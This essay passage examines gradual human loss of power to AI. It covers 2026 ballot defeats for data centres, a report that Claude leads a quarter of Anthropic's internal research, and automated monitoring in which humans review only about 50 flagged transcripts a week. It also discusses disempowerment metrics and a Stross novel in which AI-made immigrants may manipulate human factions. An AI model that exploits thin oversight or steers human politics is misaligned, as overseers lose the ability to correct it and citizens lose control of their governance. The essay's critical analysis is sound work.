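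American voters showed in 2026 that they could obstruct the AI industry. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86 per cent to 14, stopping at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to limit data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.

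Politicians had begun to respond before election day. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes how Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, once a supporter of data centres, imposed new rules on them after his opponent called him too friendly to technology firms. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott endorsed an audit of data centre development but still lost to Gina Hinojosa. Ruddock's (2026) *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* notes that she had called for a moratorium. Texans also voted on other issues, so the result is weaker evidence of how voters see AI than the local measures are.

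Money didn't always decide political outcomes either. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democracies were never able to hold economic power to account, and that those with the most political influence often avoid paying their share of tax. But Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* reports that Steve Carra, a Michigan state legislator and critic of data centres, won his primary even though groups tied to an electricity company spent nearly $300,000 trying to unseat him.

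These votes are good evidence that people won't stand by passively, but weaker evidence that voters can control where AI is going. People objected mainly to utility costs and pollution, as Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, and a company can satisfy a town by building somewhere else. Developers plan more than 1,500 AI data centres, according to an estimate in the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*, and a federal order of July 2025 eased the rules to speed up construction. The towns had power because companies needed their land, electricity and permission. A town can't use a building permit to affect how software in another state approves loans or drafts laws.

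### AI's share of AI research

People inside the AI companies are quickly handing work over to AI. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated its model Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means roughly that Claude does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

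According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news story, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. Anthropic sells Claude, so it may prefer a high figure, and Claude was in effect grading its own contribution. But the same method gave a much lower figure in February, so the rapid growth is probably real.

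The story also shows how little of this activity people look at. In August, Anthropic's software checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. Other software reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at roughly the 50 most urgent. This may be a sensible use of their time, but it means that people supervise Claude only by supervising the software that supervises it.

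Anthropic's staff can still switch Claude off or change its instructions, so they haven't lost control of the research. But doing either would slow them down a lot, and a rival might overtake them. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has called for AI developers to slow down together, which would remove that risk. He wants everyone to slow down while his own company speeds up, which puts him in much the same position as the directors in Critch's story.

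### Testing the thesis

Claims about a gradual loss of influence are hard to test, partly because people disagree about what influence is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a score from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence. It acknowledges that someone has to decide which kinds of influence count, and that the score doesn't show how influence is distributed. A dictatorship that firmly controlled its AI could score as high as a democracy. The same work calls disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining influence, and nobody could be sure of that until it was too late to act.

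The number of decisions that AI makes is also a poor measure of how much control people have lost. Davidson thinks that letting a well-meaning and more competent AI decide could increase people's control over their lives. A patient who lets her doctor choose her medicine still has control if she can change doctors. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question. It might be more useful to measure how often people overturn an AI's decisions and how hard that is.

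*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, looks for disempowerment in individual conversations, which it distinguishes from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also predicts that people will compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against AI alone. If so, the early stages will be hard to recognise because people will still hold every important job.

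The intelligence curse is easier to test. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for budgets that start to look like those of oil states. If they are right, governments that come to depend on AI revenue should spend less on schools and tolerate less dissent, and the weakest democracies should change first. If several countries relied on AI for most of their revenue for twenty years and still treated their citizens as well as before, the thesis would probably be wrong.

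### Manfred's doubts about democracy

In both Kulveit and colleagues' account and Stross's novel, humans lose power without any AI planning to conquer them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over their own governments. In the novel, however, the people of Saturn still choose their government in a free election, but the result can't bind the Vile Offspring.

Still, Stross gives culture a larger role than the election result suggests. While planning Amber's campaign, Manfred says that the assumption that all people are equally important "seems frighteningly obsolescent". That goes against Amber's reason for letting the newcomers vote. Kulveit's co-author fears a similar change, in which people talk themselves into handing over power.

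Amber suspects that the resimulated immigrants are "cognitive antibodies" from something like an immune system in the Offspring. Her family fears that this immune system will learn how to split the humans into factions and get them to kill one another. Her team has also found signs of crude tampering in refugees' brains. If she is right, the humans on Saturn could lose control of their own politics as well, and it would seem to them like an argument among themselves.
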